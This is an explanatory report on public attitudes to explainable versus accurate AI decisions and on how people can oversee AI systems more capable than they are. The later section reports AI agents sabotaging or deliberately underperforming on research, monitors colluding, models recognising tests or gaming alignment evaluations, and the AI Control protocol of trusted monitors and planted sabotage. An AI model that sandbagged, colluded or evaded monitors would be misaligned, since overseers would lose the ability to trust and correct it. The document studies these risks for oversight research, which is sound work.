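The woman in Arkansas wanted to know why her hours of care had fallen, but someone else might care more about getting the right number of hours. Researchers have asked members of the public to choose between explanation and accuracy, and the answers depend heavily on the kind of decision and on how much accuracy would be lost by requiring an explanation.

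### Giving up accuracy for an explanation

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. They described twenty uses of AI and asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was to understand the AI's decisions even if the AI was accurate. The average rating was 3.7 in both countries. Participants rated understanding about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points more important when the AI was allocating something scarce. In the first study, they cared most about understanding parole decisions and least about understanding software that organises photos. Whether the AI decided or only advised a person made no clear difference.

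High-stakes uses of AI differ from low-stakes ones in many other ways, so the researchers also wrote four versions of each case, such as an AI that allocates vaccines, varying only the stakes and the scarcity. Both still mattered, though less than before.

They then asked 1,344 Americans to trade explainability against accuracy by placing a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They leaned slightly further that way when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made them want explanations more. These findings are consistent, because someone hoping for one of the last vaccines has more reason to care about both accuracy and explanations. But the choice was rather artificial,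 since hardly anyone has a use for an AI that is never right.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe a more realistic choice. In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, the jurors chose between three systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts, one matched the experts and explained itself partially, and one was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

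| Decision | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting for a job | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with a suspected offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors gave several reasons for this pattern. One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant, however, could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to change. The jurors also doubted that there was a single best person for a job, so extra accuracy seemed to be worth less in recruitment. They worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in stroke diagnosis. High stakes can't explain the pattern, because a criminal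 case can also change someone's life.

The juries were small, and the witnesses may have influenced the votes. For the medical decisions, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke survivors. For the other two decisions, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant.

Some patients disagree with the jurors. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey in which dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight in their choices and accuracy 20.6%. 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it had decided. In this kind of survey, though, a feature's weight depends on how much the options differ on that feature, so accuracy will seem to matter less if every system on offer is fairly accurate.

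People's preferences are clearer when an explanation doesn't make the AI less accurate. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should reason more as people do, surveyed people about three kinds of AI: one that reasons like a human, one that hides its process, and one that reasons in a machine's own way. When all three were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants could imagine preferring the first. That figure probably overstates the demand, since participants could answer yes if they imagined just one such case. But they also often preferred human-style reasoning when the researchers asked about 16 specific fields.

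### A hearing before a machine

The juries and the slider tested which system people would choose, but people may also think a decision is correct and still feel that the procedure was unfair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) studied this by telling Americans about a man who lost his case before either a human judge or an algorithm. In the first experiment, 1,710 people read about a camera refund, a bail request or a manslaughter sentence. In the second, 5,086 people read only about bail. The researchers described both kinds of judge as highly accurate.

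People rated the human's procedure as fairer than the algorithm's, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. The gap was about as large for the camera as for the prison sentence. Chen and colleagues also varied whether John got a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. A hearing raised the fairness rating by about 0.29 points in the second experiment, and so did reasoning that anyone could follow on a flowchart, compared with reasoning too complex to describe in simple terms.

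People rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and understandable reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But both features improved the ratings of human judges at least as much, so the algorithm matches human judges only if they don't offer them too.

The researchers also asked how accurate and thorough people thought each judge was, how well it understood John, and whether he would feel he had been able to put his case. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, but the feeling of being heard for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions. If they are roughly right, many people didn't believe the algorithm was as accurate as described, and a good public track record might narrow the gap more than a hearing would. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why is it so hard for AI to win user trust?* similarly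 reports that seeing whether an AI's predictions had come true raised people's trust more than understanding how it had made them.

Other experiments have found no preference for human judges, or even the opposite. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people. Those who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer if it came from an AI than from a human, because they saw the AI as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased weakened this effect. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) used a game in which players could be punished for not contributing to a common fund. Players who had seriously broken the rules preferred to be punished by an algorithm when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. They thought humans and algorithms about equally fair, except that a human who chose a lighter penalty seemed fairer. John Smith's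 readers were judging somebody else's case, which may partly explain the difference.

### A person, an appeal or fewer mistakes

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each one raised the chance that people would choose a system.

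| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| It gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits it for bias | 6.8 |

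People valued the right to appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think that people may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, though they acknowledge other explanations, such as people doubting that appeals work when a system is bad. Even so, an employer probably can't make up for removing the right to appeal just by buying a more accurate system.

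An explanation was worth less than half as much as a human decision. Perhaps applicants expect a human to consider their circumstances, or perhaps they think they understand human decisions better than they do. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which people had to explain how an expert or an algorithm would reach a decision. Afterwards they were less confident that they understood either, and their confidence about the human fell further. In some cases they ended up no more confident about the human than about the algorithm. People who prefer a human judge because they find human reasons easier to follow may therefore somewhat overestimate how well they follow them.

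Having a human present is also not enough. Wang and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues in which explanations and a chance to contest the decision made it seem fairer, but human supervision did not. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

### What people do

Nobody in these surveys lost a job or went to prison, and people may act differently from how they answer. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of the job seekers they surveyed doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. People who need work may have little choice, so a company can't treat many applications as evidence that applicants approve of its methods.

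*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which experts said they distrusted AI, yet were significantly more likely to accept a mark that was too harsh if they believed an AI had given it rather than a human. Explanations can make misplaced trust worse. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that medical students treated an AI that explained its diagnoses as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was.

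People have also become less willing to accept AI decisions, according to *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which asked about decisions such as loans, medical diagnoses and the release of prisoners. Most of the experiments here describe an unnamed algorithm or AI system, and the juries met years before ChatGPT. Today's language models can explain any decision on request, so people will rarely have to choose between an explanation and none, and will more often have to decide whether to believe the explanation they get.

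### Accepting a system and being owed a reason

Suppose a health service adopts the more accurate kidney system because 33 of 36 jurors voted for it. The vote is a good reason to choose that system, since the jurors had heard the evidence and any of them might need a kidney one day. But it doesn't settle what the service owes a patient who was passed over and asks why. She never agreed to go without a reason, and three of the jurors wouldn't have agreed either. The comparison with a lottery also works only for a patient who gets a kidney.

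Van der Veer and colleagues argue that a law entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances might go against people's wishes and interests, because it could force hospitals to use less accurate systems. They are right that such a law would have a drawback, and that it makes sense to treat kidney transplants differently from criminal cases. But a hospital could use the more accurate system and still owe the patient whatever it can tell her, such as which facts about her the system used and how to correct them.

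Majorities can also be willing to give up protections that matter mainly to other people. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between judges, or between lenders, with different error rates. In the bail cases, respondents valued a three-point cut in the wrongful jailing rates of both white and minority defendants as much as removing a 20-point gap between those rates. A court can't cite that preference to show that a defendant was treated fairly.

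A high fairness rating also doesn't show that a procedure was fair. Psychologists found in 1990 that people thought a procedure was fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. Officials in Arkansas could therefore have made the cuts to home care more acceptable by holding hearings, even if the hearings didn't change anyone's hours of care.

People who tolerate a lack of explanation can also be misled about the reason for it. Nussberger and colleagues recall that when administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers, the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

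None of these experiments told people plainly that no human could ever understand the system. The machine-style reasoning in *Position* comes closest, but some of the options there were easy to understand. Respondents who accept an opaque system may be assuming that its engineers understand it, or that somebody could work out the reasons if necessary. One juror thought an explanation for a kidney decision was "only relevant for cases that go wrong and an enquiry is launched". If no human could understand the system's reasoning, the enquiry couldn't find an explanation either, and that juror might have voted differently.

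## How can people oversee AI systems that reason better than they do?

An enquiry examines a decision after it has gone wrong, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems also have to judge whether a system is safe before anyone uses it. The system may already be better than its examiners at some of the work they are judging.

### Safe because it can't do enough harm

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and lets outsiders review them. In August 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three researchers at METR, reviewed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with it, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much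 less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in Anthropic's internal version of the report also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on that internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the review but removed nothing.

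People can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing harm. This argument is attractive because nobody has to understand the model's reasoning or goals. If a model couldn't sabotage a company's research even if it tried, its goals hardly matter. But to show what a model can't do, evaluators need tasks that it fails.

Such tasks are running out. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR couldn't establish a limit. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By August models scored so well on the best of Anthropic's own tests of research tasks that the tests could no longer tell them apart, according to a security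 blog's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

Evaluators can write harder tests, but a task that takes an expert a month is expensive to try out on experts, and eventually nobody will be able to mark the answers. A model's failure on a test is also reassuring only if the model was trying to pass. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the abilities a model would need to misbehave unnoticed. The report acknowledges that these abilities might be stronger, and that models might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

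Some of the other evidence is fragile too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research, though a single such report would remove that last reason.

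Once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, overseers have to show that it wouldn't do so, or that somebody would stop it. METR found these parts of Anthropic's case weak.

### When AI does the research

In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. AI could also research AI safety. If it proposed a safety method that nobody at the company could follow, somebody would still have to decide whether to use it.

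In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranks kinds of research by how hard they are to evaluate. Work that raises a measurable score is the easiest, ordinary experimental science is harder, and conceptual research, which depends mostly on argument, is the hardest. Research on making AI safe includes all three. If an AI invents a detector for sabotaged code, people can hide sabotage in 1,000 programs and count how much of it the detector finds. But if the AI argues that a much more powerful system would stay honest even when it had the chance to seize power, nobody can test that directly, because the system might actually seize power in the first realistic test.

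Carlsmith hopes that AI can do much of the experimental work first, and that this will give people better ways to judge the conceptual work. The plan is sensible, but it depends on people having these methods before they need them, and on being able to trust the experiments even if the AI that ran them had reasons to mislead.

Experts are not very consistent even when they judge research by people. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of these papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

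Experts can also overrate an AI's ideas before anyone has tried them. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked specialists in language technology to review research proposals without knowing which ones an AI had written. The specialists rated the AI's proposals as more original than those by human experts. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal. When reviewers read the results, their ratings fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Today's models probably have better ideas, but the reviewers erred by judging from a proposal what only an experiment could reveal, and in conceptual research there may be no experiment to correct such errors.

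AI reviewers have also been easy to fool. In 2025 Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an AI write papers about experiments nobody had carried out. AI reviewers accepted about four in five of the papers that used the most effective tricks, sometimes after noting doubts about a paper's integrity.

AI may be better at spotting sabotage than deliberate underperformance. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2025) instructed AI agents to either sabotage machine-learning projects or deliberately underperform on them. Other models monitoring the agents were good at catching sabotaged code but had more trouble detecting underperformance. An agent that holds back a good idea leaves no faulty code to find. If an AI did this in safety research, its overseers might conclude that the problem was simply hard.

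### Who checks the checker?

As AI produces more work than people can read, companies use AI to check it. Anthropic's August report, for example, has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from Claude. The review may well have turned up useful criticism, but a reader who doubts Claude has little reason to be reassured by it.

Using a different model as a checker helps less than one might expect. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' ability. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so AI checkers may become less independent of one another as people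 come to depend on them more.

Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) then compared more than 350 language models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and the models picked among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

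Adding checkers helps much less when they share a blind spot. Suppose an AI system reaches 10,000 conclusions and gets 500 wrong, and each checker catches nine mistakes in ten. If the checkers' failures are unrelated, one checker leaves 50 mistakes, two leave 5, and three will usually leave none or one. Now suppose 100 of the 500 mistakes come from a blind spot that all the models share, and each checker still catches nine in ten of the rest. One checker leaves 140 mistakes, two leave 104, and even ten leave 100. The checkers would all accept those 100 wrong conclusions, and a forum might take their agreement as strong evidence that the conclusions are right.

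Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) designed oversight methods that assume the stronger model is deliberately trying to get sabotage past its overseers. In *AI Control*, a weaker model that people trust rates how suspicious each of the stronger model's programs looks, and people inspect the few most suspicious ones. The researchers also tried using a second copy of the stronger model as the monitor. To keep the two copies from colluding, the researchers mixed in programs they had sabotaged themselves. A monitor that deliberately approved sabotage would probably approve some of these too, which would alert the researchers.

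People can run this test even if they could never have found the sabotage themselves, because they planted it. They can also use it on an AI that checks research papers or benefit decisions. But they can only plant mistakes they can think of. An AI that finds all of these might still miss a kind of mistake no one has imagined, and another model trained on the same text might miss it too. Checks that work differently, such as a proof checker or a gauge reading, are less likely to miss the same mistakes.

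### Inspecting an AI and inspecting an official

Caputo is more hopeful about oversight. In his account, American government is stuck in a "capability-accountability trap". Agencies need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for courts and citizens to follow. The records and reasons that courts rely on have grown so long that they are hard to follow too. The government recently took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. Caputo thinks AI could let overseers question such records at much lower cost. More speculatively, he suggests that better methods for inspecting and supervising AI may eventually let people verify an agency's reasoning in ways that are impossible with human officials.

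Human officials are hard to inspect. If a licensing officer turns down an application, nobody can return him to his earlier state of mind and show him the same file with a different surname. An auditor with a stored copy of an AI system can run this test a thousand times, and the system won't remember the earlier attempts. For this reason, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination could be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person, provided the law requires the algorithm's users to keep the necessary records.

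As with the Austrian customer's credit check, this test works even if nobody understands the system's reasoning. But a file with 50 yes-or-no facts has more than a thousand trillion possible versions, so the auditor has to guess which changes are worth trying. The test also shows only what affected the decision, which may be unwise even if nothing improper affected it.

An AI system is also easy to inspect only for people to whom its owner gives access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a great deal of private information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one gap this left. In its public report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet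 by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said the true figure could plausibly be above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version would not have known how close to 2 the company thought the figure was.

In October, three weeks before METR published that assessment, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that such an arrangement would not be enough, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and by its own account has some staff with strong social ties to people at AI companies. The publication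 terms answer part of this objection, but Anthropic can still dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

Rost is much less optimistic than Caputo about what better arrangements could achieve. Rost imagines giving a superintelligent system limited powers to govern and tests the idea against six requirements. It fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions might solve two of these problems:

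- **Keeping the system's powers within limits.** The system would do any task better than the people responsible for it, so there would be constant pressure to give it more to do. A law could set boundaries that courts can enforce.
- **Coping with breakdowns.** A government could plan for the system's failure, for instance by keeping enough trained staff to take over.

Rost thinks the other two problems need new political theory. Citizens would have no justification they could follow, and they would live permanently under a more capable system whose decisions they couldn't effectively contest.

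Caputo and Rost mostly have different systems in mind. An agency's AI may be far better than a judge at reading 700,000 comments and still reach conclusions that the judge can understand. Rost's two hardest problems arise only if the system's reasoning is beyond people or its superiority is permanent, and no AI result that has baffled experts so far has clearly been beyond human understanding. The second problem might also be less serious than it seems, because people can keep power over things they don't understand. A parliament can cut off a system's funding without following its reasoning. But Rost points out that the system would understand its overseers far better than they understood it, so it might persuade them never to use that power.

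### Policies for the meantime

Overseers can reduce how much they need to understand by restricting what they let AI do. Each restriction gives up some of the benefits of better reasoning.

| Policy | What people must still understand | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate only tasks with checkable results | What to ask for, and how to run the check | Help with questions that have no check, such as most questions of policy |
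| Prefer steps that people can undo | What a bad result looks like, in time to go back | Speed, and any benefit that takes one large step |
| Widen the system's authority in stages | Whether success at one stage predicts success at the next | Good decisions that the system could have made earlier |
| Refuse to act on conclusions nobody can defend | The case for each decision | Every correct decision that people can't justify in time |
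| Slow down AI development | Whether evaluation has caught up | Earlier cures and other benefits, and perhaps a lead over less careful developers |

Delegating only checkable work to AI could make it harder for an AI company to oversee its models, even though the policy seems the safest. It is much easier to check a higher score on a programming test than an argument that the next model will be safe. A company that followed the rule strictly would therefore automate the work that makes models more capable and leave much of the safety work to people, who are slower. The gap between the models and their overseers might then grow faster than before.

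People need less insight to oversee steps they can reverse. Rost holds that an override must not require abilities its users lack. A city that dislikes what an AI has done to its traffic lights can restore the old timings without knowing why the new ones failed. This works only while the old arrangement still exists. A hospital that lets AI plan the staffing of one ward at a time can go back to human planning after any ward, but only while it still has someone who knows how to plan a rota. Sometimes the only useful step can't be undone, as when a dam may fail within days.

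Staged authority gives an AI system simple cases first and harder ones later, much as doctors are trained, but AI models change faster than doctors do. By the 3/*n* rule, an office would need 3,000 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. At 25 cases a day, that takes 120 working days, or nearly six months. The vendor may have replaced the model by then, and the office would have to decide how much of the old record still counts. If it restarts the count with each new model, the system may never get past the first stage.

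How much harm comes from refusing to act depends on what counts as a defence. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without an agreed explanation of how it works, and they can defend this by pointing to trials. If a good trial counts as a defence, a hospital can test an AI's unexplained recommendation and then use it. If the hospital insists on first-order reasons, patients may die because no one can explain a recommendation that would have saved them. Suppose that each year an AI recommends an operation for 200 patients and no surgeon can say why, and that 30 of them would die without it and 10 with it. If the hospital refused to operate, 20 more patients would die each year, and it would never learn this unless it ran a trial. A trial also takes time, which the director of the water authority did not have.

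### Slowing down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop the most advanced AI first. He would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. A court could judge a company's care without understanding the model, but damages are little use after a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough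 on its own.

Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. METR had about two weeks to test Claude Mythos 5.1. For that assessment, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Evaluators inside the company could work faster, but two weeks is still a short time to investigate a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

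Critics think the plan falls far short. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimated Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Research would resume only if China seemed determined to continue, and then as slowly as the race allowed. Mowshowitz doubts that careful management can make the risks acceptable, and thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

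Voluntary limits are also easy to change. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI brings cures sooner, some people will die during any slowdown who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can yet say how long a slowdown would have to last. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that the models learned to game the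 tests during training. A government can enforce a fixed wait of 90 days without such a method, but the wait will end even if the evaluators have not learned what they needed to know.
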